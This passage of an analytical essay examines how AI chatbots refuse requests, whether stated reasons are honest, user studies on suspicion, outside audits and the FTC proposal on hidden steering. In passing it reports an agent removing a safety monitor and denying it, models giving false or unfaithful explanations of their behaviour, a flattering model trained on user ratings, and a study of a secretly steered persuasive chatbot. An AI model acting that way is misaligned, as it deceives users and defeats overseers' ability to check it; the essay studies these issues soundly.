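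Even the best refusals scored badly. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they could tell to some extent that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. A developer that trained a model on these ratings would teach it to guess. Participants also rated the answers of systems that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of the system that never refused.

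Dissatisfaction with individual replies also didn't carry over to the system as a whole. At the end, participants rated the system on 13 points, including whether it was trustworthy, reliable and likeable, and the five groups gave similar ratings. But people who strongly disliked uncertainty preferred the system that never refused. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so the people who most dislike refusals may benefit most from them.

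This experiment provides little evidence about suspicion, because its refusals gave participants little reason to be suspicious. The reasons given for refusing all concerned missing or conflicting knowledge, none mentioned a policy, and the researchers left out polarising subjects such as politics and religion. Users might react very differently if a chatbot said it couldn't find enough information about a company's lobbying than if it said the same about a point of biology.

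Nahar and colleagues also scripted the reasons. They had correct answers to all the questions and chose which reason to attach to each refusal. Satisfaction still rose, and because participants couldn't check the reasons, the increase can't have depended on whether the reasons were true. The second Flight 800 study couldn't establish that a stated reason reduced suspicion at all.

Outside the laboratory, some of the best-known evidence comes from Reddit, where moderators remove many posts and explain only some of the removals. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied a sample of 32 million posts and found that people who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. In a related survey of 907 people whose posts had just been removed, 37% didn't understand why, and those who had received an explanation were more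 likely to consider the removal fair. Moderators chose when to explain, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Reddit users can also check an explanation against the community's published rules and their own post, which chatbot users usually can't do.

### Liking a reply and knowing what is behind it

These researchers measured satisfaction, frustration, votes and trust, but not whether users believed the AI was concealing something. A user can be angry at a refusal without suspecting concealment, or happy with an answer that leaves out the one fact she needed. The transparency rating used by Zheng and colleagues comes closest to measuring suspicion of concealment, but an evasive reply scored well on it.

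People who think a chatbot is working against them trust it only slightly less, so trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring that suspicion directly. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot challenged participants' misconceptions after the researchers had led some participants to see it as politically biased. Those who received the stronger version of this treatment found the chatbot less persuasive by 0.31 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance between one person's score and the average). Their willingness to have an AI challenge their opinions again fell by 0.20 standard deviations, and their general trust in AI chatbots fell by only 0.10.

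The researchers in that experiment created the suspicion themselves, so the experiment can't show whether people notice a bias that really exists. Testing that requires letting people use a chatbot with a hidden instruction. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) did this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, although they studied slanted answers rather than refusals.

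Researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and other common features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into groups. For the next eight weeks, some had a chatbot with a secret instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was told to do this only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation, such as one about jobs or household finances. Another program deleted closing paragraphs in which the argument seemed forced. Everyone else used the same chatbot without the instruction.

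The hidden instruction moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in a separate group that had a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. Users of the steered chatbot still rated it 0.128 standard deviations higher than other users rated theirs on whether it was trying to persuade them, and 0.120 higher on whether it felt biased, but their trust in it was no different.

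Unusually, suspicion can be checked against the truth here, and it was slightly accurate. Suppose a user counts as suspicious if she rates the chatbot's efforts to persuade her above the average rating for the ordinary version. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 50% of the ordinary chatbot's users would be suspicious, compared with about 55% of the steered chatbot's users. The gap is five percentage points, where perfect discrimination would give 100.

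Basic income came up in conversation for only 60% of people with the steered chatbot, so the rest had nothing to notice. If all the extra suspicion came from the 60%, the effect among them would be about 0.21 standard deviations, and about 58% of them would count as suspicious. People therefore had some ability to detect the steering, but most couldn't have identified the steered chatbot with any confidence.

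The unchanged trust ratings are more worrying. Anyone who monitored only those ratings would have found nothing wrong with a chatbot that was secretly arguing with its users. Trust ratings would be just as unreliable for judging refusals. If a new wording raised trust, a developer couldn't tell whether users now understood the refusals more accurately or had merely stopped wondering about them.

Experiments on wording have a further difficulty, even if they ask about concealment directly. Zheng and colleagues and Nahar and colleagues controlled which kind of refusal each participant saw. This is the right way to learn how a wording makes people feel, but it also means that the wording carries no information about the system behind it.

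If every chatbot is equally likely to say "I can't discuss this because of our privacy rules", reading that sentence should leave a user's suspicion unchanged, as a consistent Glomar response would. An explanation is informative when a dishonest system would find it harder to give. For example, if the 5% of chatbots with a hidden instruction used the sentence half as often as others, perhaps because their makers risked a penalty for lying, reading it should lower a user's estimate that her chatbot has such an instruction from 5% to about 2.6%.

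A better experiment would give some people a chatbot with a hidden instruction and others one without, and both chatbots would sometimes refuse requests. In one version, the chatbots would have to state the real reason for each refusal, and in another they could say anything. After several weeks, the researchers would ask users whether they thought somebody had secretly instructed the chatbot, who it was and how sure they were. The better refusals would be those that left users' suspicions closest to the facts, even if those users were less satisfied. Velez and colleagues have shown that it is practical to test a hidden instruction over two months of everyday use, but none of these experiments has combined a hidden instruction with refusals.

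## What an honest refusal can say

Until an experiment combines hidden instructions with refusals, developers have to reason about what each sentence of a refusal would lead a user to believe. To refuse honestly, a system must admit that it is withholding something, name the kind of cause behind the refusal, and give no reason it can't vouch for.

### Admitting that something is missing

A user who knows that an answer is incomplete can look for the rest elsewhere. If an AI system lists only six of a drug's nine side effects, one more sentence, such as "I've left some out", is enough for the user to know to check the leaflet.

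A system should mention an omission when the user asked for the missing part and a restriction removed it, but it doesn't need to mention details it skipped to keep a summary short. Every answer leaves something out, and listing every omission would make answers unreadable.

A refusal can also suggest that a system is withholding information it doesn't have. If a user asks for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and the chatbot replies that it isn't allowed to share private numbers, the user will conclude that there is a number. Son and colleagues found that refusals from ignorance and refusals on safety grounds look much alike inside small models, so such mix-ups probably happen. When a system hasn't established whether it could answer, it can say that it is declining without having tried.

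Admissions don't help with slanted answers. The newer Qwen models rarely refuse but still follow the party line. A model that learned a slant in training may also have no record of anything it left out.

### Naming the kind of cause

What a user should do after a refusal depends on what caused it, and so does the evidence that could back up a stated cause:

| Kind of cause | What could support the statement | What the user can do |
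|---|---|---|
| Law | A filter or instruction that the company has tagged with the law | Use a system outside that jurisdiction, or object to the law |
| Developer's policy | A written rule and a record that it applied | Try another developer's system |
| Operator's rule | The system prompt, which the model can read | Try the developer's own product |
| Safety judgement | Often only the model's own account | Explain the purpose, or ask for general guidance |
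| Ignorance | A failed search, or tests of what the model knows | Look elsewhere |
| Fault | An error log | Try again |

These causes overlap. If a company turns a law into a policy and the policy into a filter, "a filter blocked this" is true, but the user learns very little from it. It is more useful to name the earliest cause the company can document, which here is the law.

"Safety" is the easiest label to apply too broadly. OpenAI openly lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the goals of its Model Spec, alongside preventing serious harm to users and others. Either goal can lead to a refusal, but a user would probably feel differently about each. A developer could use "safety" only for harm to people and "company policy" for risks to itself.

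Some refusals give so many reasons that the user can't tell which of them mattered. When the Oversight Board asked Claude Opus 4 for political material criticising a government, the model said the material could put people at risk, involve the model in activities "outside my appropriate role", inflame tensions, or serve purposes that the model couldn't predict. The first reason is a safety judgement and the second sounds like a company policy. The user can't tell whether the model would have helped if one of them hadn't applied.

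### What a model knows about its own reasons

Training a model to explain each refusal might not meet the first two requirements, because a model writes explanations the way it writes everything else, by choosing likely words. Nothing in that process forces the explanation to depend on whatever caused the refusal. The Oversight Board warns that the reasons models give do not reliably explain their behaviour and offer only clues about their data and training. Models nevertheless tend to present these reasons confidently, as fact. GPT-4.1, for example, made an excuse about the length of the Uyghur article that its own record contradicted.

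Models can be wrong about what they did as well as why they did it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A denial like that could be a deception or a mistake, but either way a user who relied on it would have been misinformed.

Many recent models write out a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace may not show why a model refused. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues slipped hints into questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. The traces usually left out the hint, although it had evidently influenced the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites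 this work along with other studies in which the correctness of a trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer.

Users of the leading commercial chatbots don't normally see the full trace, which is itself an account of the model's reasoning. OpenAI shows only a summary, partly for competitive reasons and partly because the trace may contain material that breaks the company's own rules, such as reasoning about forbidden answers.

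Someone investigating an odd refusal could still use the model's explanations as leads. But a user who gets one refusal needs the explanation to be right in that case, and the model usually can't guarantee that.

Other parts of the system can sometimes identify the reason for a refusal. An output filter can record which rule it applied, and the software can print a label from that record without involving the model. The model can also report an operator's instruction more reliably than a trained habit, because the instruction's text is in its context. It can truthfully state that it has an instruction covering the subject, though this doesn't establish that the instruction caused the refusal, since the model might have refused without it.

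A developer could settle that question by sending the same request repeatedly, with and without the instruction. If the model refused ten times out of ten with the instruction and once in ten without it, the instruction would almost certainly be the cause. Running twenty extra requests for every refusal would be expensive, but the developer could test each common rule once and reuse the result for similar requests.

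When a refusal comes from a trained habit, there is no sentence in the model's instructions to remove. If the developer knows it trained the model to avoid a subject, it can say so in its own name. If the developer doesn't know the cause either, the most the model can honestly write is that it tends to decline such requests and can't reliably explain why. This will often disappoint the user, but a confidently worded guess would be worse.

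### Explanations that win trust

False reasons matter more because people are poor at spotting bad explanations. Palod and colleagues gave high school graduates hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and answers from the model DeepSeek-R1. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves.

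There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw some form of explanation:

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| The full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
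| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures support a weaker claim, because people who saw the full trace did this as well as those who saw both sides, and even those who saw the one-sided argument did better than those who saw no explanation. Each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements, so the fall from 54% to 47% in the last row is about one standard error.

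One-sided explanations seem to have made people readier to accept right answers without making them better at catching wrong ones. Another result is more striking for refusals. When asked whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, participants said yes 83% of the time for the one-sided argument and only 56.5% of the time for the actual trace. But a different model had written the one-sided argument afterwards, so it couldn't have been a record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer.

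The experiment involved exam answers, and the effect on refusals could differ. A reader can try to follow the steps of an argument about a physics problem, but "I don't discuss this for safety reasons" has no steps to follow, so a false version should be even harder to detect. Palod and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who saw one reply at a time, as chatbot users do, found unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as genuine ones.

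Explanations sometimes help. *LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a small study in which 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how much trust one party deserved, with and without a model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%, presumably because they contained the information the volunteers needed. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. In a refusal, the nearest equivalent to a source would be a reference to a rule that the user can look up.

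### What the published rules ask for

Anthropic's constitution, its public account of how Claude should act, asks Claude to be open about declining a request but doesn't require it to always give reasons. This matches the requirement to admit when something is being withheld, and it doesn't push Claude to invent explanations. But it also allows refusals with no explanation, which leave the user unable to tell whose rule was applied.

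OpenAI's approach is more rule-based. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's principles of action with the constitution's emphasis on character, and thinks the October 2026 revision widened the difference. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI told its models to say when they can't follow an instruction and then attempt the rest of the request. This would rule out silently completing only part of a request, although OpenAI made exceptions for privileged information.

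According to Newsroom America, the October 2026 revision also treats being truthful about the model's uncertainty as part of honesty. A model that applied this principle consistently would not present a guess about its own motives as fact. Mowshowitz also notes a new section that says the model should support human oversight and make its actions legible, which supports the same conclusion.

Neither company's rules apply to every product. OpenAI doesn't require operators to be as open as it aims to be itself, and points out that users can always get a transparent experience from its own products, such as ChatGPT. That helps only users who know that a shop's or bank's chatbot is withholding something, which depends on operators at least admitting it.

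The Oversight Board wants companies to notify users clearly and specifically when a legal restriction, an explicit company policy, a formal government request or informal government pressure has led to a refusal or influenced an answer. The notice would identify the restriction and the jurisdiction. In principle, it could also alert users to slanted answers, which a notice limited to refusals would miss.

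The Board sensibly puts this duty on the company, because the company can check its records and the model can't. For example, when researchers in Australia asked Gemini 3 Pro to criticise the king of Thailand, it refused and cited Thai law. To issue the notice honestly, Google would have to find out whether it really applies that law to Australian users. It would then have to defend the practice or admit that the model had picked up the restriction without anyone deciding on it.

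The proposal has gaps. A company can't announce a learned restriction it doesn't know about, so the Board also wants developers to search for restrictions their models have picked up unintentionally. Companies have most reason to keep quiet about restrictions caused by informal pressure, since a phone call from a minister may leave no document behind. Users would also need a different message when a model can't answer because it lacks the information or has a technical fault.

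### Five refusals of one question

Imagine that a user asks a chatbot whether the company that made it lobbied against a bill to regulate AI. The model could answer from news reports, but the company doesn't let it discuss the company's own lobbying. Here are five ways the system could decline:

| Refusal | Does the system admit withholding? | Does it name the kind of cause? | Can it vouch for the reason? |
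|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Yes | No | It gives none |
| "I have no information about any lobbying." | No | It names ignorance, falsely | No |
| "To keep our chats respectful, I stay out of politics." | Yes | It names a different policy | No |
| "I'm declining to answer, and I can't reliably tell you why." | Yes | No | It gives none and admits this |
| "I'm not answering. Rule 12 on my developer's public list bars me from discussing its lobbying." | Yes | Yes, the developer's policy | Yes, if the list contains the rule and the rule applied |

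A refusal that admits uncertainty about its cause is honest only if the system really cannot determine the cause. A developer that knew about the rule behind the refusal and trained the model to claim uncertainty would be using the model to evade the question.

Suppose that before asking, the user thinks there is a 5% chance that the chatbot has a hidden instruction protecting its maker. It is easiest to follow what happens next in odds. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and Bayes' rule multiplies them by how much likelier the message is with a hidden instruction than without one. (The likelihoods here are again illustrative.)

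If the bare refusal is twice as likely from a chatbot with a hidden instruction, the odds of a hidden instruction become 2 to 19, a probability of about 9.5%. Any developer could print the appeal to respect, and if chatbots with and without hidden instructions use it equally often, her estimate should stay at 5%. The same goes for the admission of uncertainty, which a dishonest developer could easily copy.

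Citing the numbered rule can work better if outsiders can check it. If a chatbot with no hidden instruction is ten times as likely to send such a message as one with a hidden instruction, the odds of a hidden instruction fall to 1 to 190, a probability of about 0.5%. That estimate is for some further, undisclosed instruction, since the rule about lobbying is no longer hidden. The user now knows that the company restricts its chatbot for its own benefit, and she may well think worse of the company, with good reason.

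Citing a rule number isn't enough by itself to ease suspicion. A company could publish rule 12 and keep another rule secret. If nobody could check whether the list was complete, the message would be little better than the appeal to respect. If the user looked up rule 12 and found that it didn't exist, she should become much more suspicious.

The same arithmetic shows why a soothing pretext does harm. A careful reader of the appeal to respect still puts the chance of a hidden instruction at 5%, but a trusting one may treat the appeal like a checkable reason and drop to 0.5%. If 10,000 trusting users got that message from different chatbots, their estimates would imply about 52 hidden instructions, when the real number would be about 500. They would be calmer than users who got a bare refusal, but their estimates would be much less accurate. If developers with something to hide used soothing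 wording twice as often as others, that wording should raise suspicion to 9.5%, though it would probably lower it instead.

### What openness costs

The most serious objection to explaining a refusal is that the explanation could help people who want to cause harm. Yuan and colleagues point out that someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display could be planning a holiday show, doing a school project or building explosives. If the chatbot said which phrase had triggered the refusal, a bomb-maker would know what to delete before asking again. Giving only the general reason reveals much less, because a bomb-maker who reads "I've left out the figures because they could help someone build a bomb" learns nothing he didn't already know.

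Some would also hide the omission from him, because he may waste time on a plan that can't work if he doesn't know a step is missing. This could occasionally stop someone, but everyone who asks gets the same incomplete answer. If people with bad intentions expect a chatbot to hold back, as the experiment by Zheng and colleagues tentatively suggests, silent omissions mainly mislead people who mean no harm.

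In a few situations, giving the reason for a refusal would do harm. A law may forbid a bank to tell a customer that it has reported him for suspected money laundering, so its chatbot can't give that as the reason for refusing to discuss a delayed payment. The bank can have the chatbot decline all questions about payment reviews in the same words and say that it never gives reasons on that subject. As with any Glomar response, this protects the secret only if customers who aren't under suspicion get the same reply.

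Length is a smaller problem, because four of the five refusals above take one sentence and the fifth takes two. Developers could also put the details behind a link, so that people who have already seen the reason don't have to read it again. That might reduce the fatigue that Nahar and colleagues may have found when reasons repeated.

Reasons can also sound preachy, and the votes Pasch studied suggest that people dislike being told their request is unethical. An honest refusal doesn't need a moral lesson. The system can say "The company that made me doesn't allow this," which identifies who is responsible without judging the user. If the developer's real reason is that something would hurt people, the system can briefly state the danger and stop.

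Operators who worry that even a short reason could expose a confidential rule can usually reveal who made the rule without revealing what it contains. A travel agency's chatbot could say, "The agency limits what I can tell you about other companies' tickets." This reveals that the limit exists, which may embarrass the agency, and some customers will check a rival's prices. They will be right to do so, because the chatbot would not tell them if the rival was cheaper.

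## What outsiders must be able to check

A dishonest developer can copy every sentence of an honest refusal, even the reference to a numbered rule, so something outside the conversation has to make lying risky.

Economists study this problem as signalling. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence explained how employers could learn about a worker's ability from a degree even if studying taught nothing useful. This works only if studying is easier for capable workers, so that the degree is worth the effort for them and not for others. An advertising campaign about honesty costs a dishonest company as much as an honest one, so the public learns very little from it, even if it is expensive.

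For an AI company, the difference in cost comes mainly from the risk of getting caught. Suppose that looking trustworthy is worth $10 million to a company, and that publishing its rules and cooperating with testers costs $1 million. An honest company comes out $9 million ahead. A company that publishes a false list gets the same $9 million, but loses $50 million if outsiders discover the hidden rule. (The figures are illustrative.) Lying pays only if

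chance of getting caught × $50 million < $9 million,

which means a chance below 18%. Above that, a company with something to hide does better to publish nothing, and a published list starts to mean something.

Several kinds of evidence could raise the chance of getting caught:

| Evidence | What outsiders would learn | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published behaviour rules | What the company says it wants withheld | Secret rules, and habits nobody intended |
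| Published system prompts | The standing instructions in a product | Training, output filters and other operators' prompts |
| A dated log of changes | Whether somebody changed a rule, and when | Drift that nobody decided on |
| Reports of government requests | Which states asked for what | Secret orders, and censorship that no state had to request |
| Regular paired tests | Whether matched requests get equal treatment | The cause, and any subject left out |
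| Accounts of incidents | What failed and who was responsible | Incidents that nobody noticed |

### Rules, prompts and change logs

The behaviour rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish are useful even when a model departs from them, because outsiders can use them to hold the companies to account. OpenAI says that any refusal outside its Model Spec is unintended. If a tester finds that a model consistently refuses a request in a way the Model Spec doesn't support, either the model has a defect or OpenAI's statement is false.

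System prompts are closer to what users encounter. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since 2024, and xAI began publishing Grok's in 2025, although Willison found xAI's record incomplete. Three American digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, favour such disclosure in their joint *Comments* (2026) to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. They point out that the text already exists, so a company can disclose it without writing a statement of its values. They also cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported at least some transparency about system prompts.

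A company that had to publish its prompts could train the same tendency into the model instead. But publication would still make concealment harder, because training takes longer than adding a sentence to a prompt and usually involves more people, any of whom might reveal it.

Some prompts contain secrets, such as a bank's pending merger. The bank could publish a hash of its prompt, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if anyone alters a word. An auditor who later saw the prompt could recompute the code and confirm that the text was the same one the bank had hashed. A match would not prove that the chatbot used that prompt, so the auditor would also need access to the running system.

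Dated logs would help outsiders investigate why a system's refusals changed over time. A log of changes to America.gov's settings could have shown whether officials intervened between its candid answers in the morning and its refusals in the afternoon. Dai and colleagues had no such log to consult when they saw refusals on abortion rise in September 2025. OpenAI dates the versions of its Model Spec, but these record changes in what the company wants. A new filter or further training can change refusals without any change to the document.

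### Requests from governments

Since 2010, Google has published figures on government requests to remove content. OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on government requests for user data, such as conversations, but these don't cover government requests for a chatbot to avoid a subject.

According to *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026), the Oversight Board asks AI companies to disclose and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output at any stage of its life. It also wants each company to publish a policy on demands that conflict with international human rights law. Publishing the policy in advance lets readers notice when the company departs from it.

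Such reports would help narrow down why models more often refused to criticize restrictive governments, which the Board's results could not show. Calvert says that people planning a lawful protest in Brisbane against events in China might get less help than people protesting against a more tolerant government. If a company reported no requests from Beijing, that would be evidence against direct pressure. The company could still have censored in advance to avoid trouble, so a good report would also list the restrictions it adopted without being asked.

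Some national security orders for user information forbid the company that receives them from disclosing them. Reddit's transparency report for 2014 stated that the company had never received such an order. The next year's report omitted the statement, and Reddit's chief executive declined to explain why. Many readers inferred that Reddit had received an order, which they could do only because the earlier report had included the statement.

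### Tests by outsiders

Regular tests by outsiders are the only item in the table that doesn't rely on what the company says. Dai and colleagues, and the Oversight Board, have shown that small teams can run these tests.

Random testing is a stronger deterrent against hidden rules that cover many subjects. Suppose testers pick 100 of 1,000 subjects at random, and testing an affected subject always exposes the rule. A rule that covers ten subjects has about a 65% chance of discovery, well above the 18% at which lying is no longer worthwhile. A rule that covers only one subject, such as the company's lobbying, has a 10% chance, so the company would still be tempted to keep it. Testers can improve those odds by always including subjects that a company has an obvious motive to restrict, such as its owner, its lawsuits and the governments it depends on.

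Outside testers also have to keep their questions private. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software recognised test conditions and cut pollution only then. A developer that knew the questions could similarly make exceptions for them, or train the model until it passed. Testers should use the ordinary app as well as the programmers' interface, because the two can have different prompts and filters.

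### Developers' tests of even-handedness

Some developers have begun to publish their own tests. In October 2025, OpenAI described a test of political bias with about 500 questions on 100 topics, some worded neutrally and others slanted to the left or right. It scored answers on five kinds of bias, including refusing political questions without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in real use showed any sign of political bias. But that estimate covers all replies, most of which are about things like code and recipes and offer no opportunity for political bias, so the rate among replies to political questions could be much higher.

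Anthropic followed in November 2025 with a test of 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair approaching the same issue from the left and from the right. A Claude model judged whether the two replies were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic counted refusals separately, and Opus 4.1 refused about 5% of the requests. These models are now old, but Anthropic released the questions and grading instructions, so anyone can repeat the test on newer ones.

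That release matters more than the scores, since a company that invites others to check its figures takes a greater risk if it inflates them. The test still has weaknesses, since Anthropic chose the topics, its own model did the main grading, and the test covered only American politics in single exchanges. A model can also treat two sides equally and still be inaccurate, because one side may have the facts wrong.

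Other critics doubt that there is a neutral point to measure from. Public Knowledge and its partners argue that turning a raw language model into a useful one always involves somebody's judgement. They quote Rozado and Tetlock, who observe that even a representative panel of human raters would pass on the assumptions of its own society. They also cite a review of AI benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, who found weaknesses in nearly every paper they examined. These objections count against calling a model "unbiased", but they matter much less for a simple comparison of refusals, because the tester only needs to know whether the same rule produced the same result.

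The tests have a larger gap on questions of loyalty. In July 2025, Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's opinions. Four months later, it scored 96% on Anthropic's test. xAI may have fixed the problem by then, but the test could not have shown whether it had, because it compared how the model treated left and right, not how it treated Musk and other people.

### Accounts of what went wrong

When something goes wrong in public, a company can explain it in enough detail that others could contradict the explanation if it were false. OpenAI did not do this when it said that a tool had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, because it did not say who had put names on the list or why.

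OpenAI did much better in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. It began withdrawing the update within days and published two explanations. In the second, it identified a likely cause, a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also admitted that some of its expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off before release, and that it had released the model anyway. A company protecting its image would have little reason to invent that detail, and employees could have contradicted it if it were false.

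Fixing a fault quickly can make it harder for outsiders to check what caused it. Amazon quickly corrected Alexa's answers about Trump and Harris, which was right for voters, but the correction removed the behaviour outsiders would have needed to test Amazon's explanation. A company can avoid this by keeping a copy of the faulty version and letting an independent examiner run it.

### The FTC's proposal on hidden steering

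All of this works better if lying about an AI system carries a legal penalty. On 1 July 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on companies that distort their systems' outputs to serve "undisclosed ideological objectives". President Trump had ordered the statement in December 2025, as part of an effort to limit state regulation of AI.

The FTC relies on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business conduct. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) sets out the test that the agency has used since 1984. Conduct is deceptive if a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decisions. The FTC applies this to AI in three steps:

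1. AI companies advertise their systems as tools that aim for the best and most accurate answer.
2. Consumers therefore expect that aim.
3. A company that secretly steers its system towards a different aim has misled them.

Steering can be unlawful whatever the company's motive. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the FTC lists profit, a wish to shape public opinion and even compliance with state law as possible reasons. But Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that the FTC generally doesn't have the same concern about inaccuracies caused by technical limits.

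The FTC's main example is a company that trains its model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts, but the theory applies more widely. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that users might equally expect product recommendations to serve their interests rather than those of paid partners. The theory would then cover the travel agency that secretly hides rivals' fares. It seems it would also cover a company that advertised an open and objective chatbot while secretly forbidding it to discuss the company's lobbying. It would probably not cover a refusal that nobody intended.

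A company can avoid liability by disclosing its other aims. As PPC Land describes the standard, a notice buried in the terms of service isn't enough, and the disclosure must be more prominent and persistent the further the system departs from what consumers expect. This would be an improvement, since users now often get no notice at all. But the easiest way for a company to protect itself would be to display a permanent banner saying that the system "may prioritise other objectives". If every company did this, users still couldn't tell which systems were steered, or on which subjects.

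### Objections to the proposal

Moriarty, who advised a previous FTC chair, stresses that the theory covers claims about a model, not the model's own output. A company could give its chatbot any politics it liked, as long as the company didn't imply otherwise. The difficulty is how much the FTC infers from a company's silence. In *International Harvester*, a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel, the FTC declined to treat pure omissions as deception because that rule would have almost no limits.

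The American Civil Liberties Union (2026) compares a developer's rules for its model to a social media platform's rules for posts, which the Supreme Court has treated as protected editorial choices. It objects that the open-ended disclosure standard would give officials wide discretion to police those choices. Public Knowledge and its partners ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers, with an agency deciding which papers had put ideology before accuracy and how large their disclaimers must be. They accept that the government may be able to make a company disclose plain facts, such as the text of a system prompt, but not make it confess to putting its beliefs before the truth.

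The FTC's evidence is also thin. Public Knowledge and its partners note that the agency cites no survey, study or complaint data on what consumers expect. They add that the companies quoted in the FTC's own footnotes make different promises, with xAI selling Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic selling Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". ZwillGen, another law firm, argues in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that the proposal misunderstands how developers build these systems. PPC Land finds no clear line in the proposal between routine safety training and forbidden steering, which matters for refusals because many of them come from safety training.

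The objection about political slant bears most directly on whether the public would form accurate beliefs. The examples that critics quote, "equity" and "historical injustices", come from one side of American politics. If companies expect the FTC to punish only steering to the left, a company that steers to the right has less to fear from lying, and the public has less reason to believe its assurances. Section 5 also applies to businesses, not federal agencies, so it would not cover instructions that officials gave to America.gov.

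The proposal also has supporters, including the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that wants it to go further. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the institute asks the FTC to require a label on answers that rely heavily on material from adversarial governments. Such a label could expose some slanted answers. Labeling is feasible when a chatbot searches the web and cites a state news agency, but much harder when the slant comes from training data, because no single answer can be traced to a particular source.

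The supporters and the opponents nearly agree that companies should have evidence for the claims they make. FDD thinks a company that advertises accuracy should keep records of its main data sources, and Public Knowledge and its partners suggest using benchmark results to support claims that companies already make. Either approach would penalise false advertising without asking an official to decide what a neutral answer is.

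The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is not in force. At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register listed it as a proposal with no effective date, after comments had closed on 31 July. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations had asked the FTC to withdraw it. Even a final version would create no new legal duties by itself. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) explains that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can issue, and that the FTC would have to test its theory in court, case by case.

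### Duties to explain a restriction

The EU's Digital Services Act generally requires a service that removes or demotes a user's post, or suspends her account because of it, to tell her what it did and why. The service must also identify the law or term of service involved, state whether software made the decision and explain how to challenge it. European users should therefore be told when a platform deliberately demotes their posts for breaking its rules, which addresses part of the old complaint about shadowbanning.

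The duty protects information that users supply, so it doesn't seem to cover a chatbot's refusal to produce text of its own. The Act puts heavier duties on search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. But those duties concern matters such as risk assessments, audits and access for researchers, and would not tell a user why a chatbot refused a particular request. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make clear that a chatbot is a machine, but that requirement doesn't cover explaining refusals either.

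Suppose a chatbot refuses to write a flyer about the king of Thailand because its developer has decided to follow Thai law everywhere. Under the Oversight Board's proposal, the user would learn which law applied and where it came from. The FTC's theory would help her only if the company had led consumers to expect something else, and then only after an investigation. The European duty probably wouldn't help her. The Board's proposal fits the problem best, but companies are free to ignore it.

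### Whether openness backfires

Publishing more also gives suspicious readers more to misread. In 2025, Anthropic's published prompts for Claude included the winner of the 2024 presidential election and an instruction not to mention it unless it was relevant. Anthropic probably wanted to update a model whose knowledge might be out of date without having it bring up the election in every conversation. But a screenshot of the instruction alone would look like an order to keep quiet about an election.

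Some experiments suggest that disclosing more does not always increase trust. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues (2013) found in experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea that government transparency had a small and sometimes negative effect on trust. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec studied 103 students on an online course whose peers graded their essays. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the grading system less, unless they had read a short explanation of how it adjusted the scores. Adding the raw scores and further detail cancelled this benefit. A refusal is similar to a disappointing grade, so a brief reason might do more for a user's trust than a long technical disclosure.

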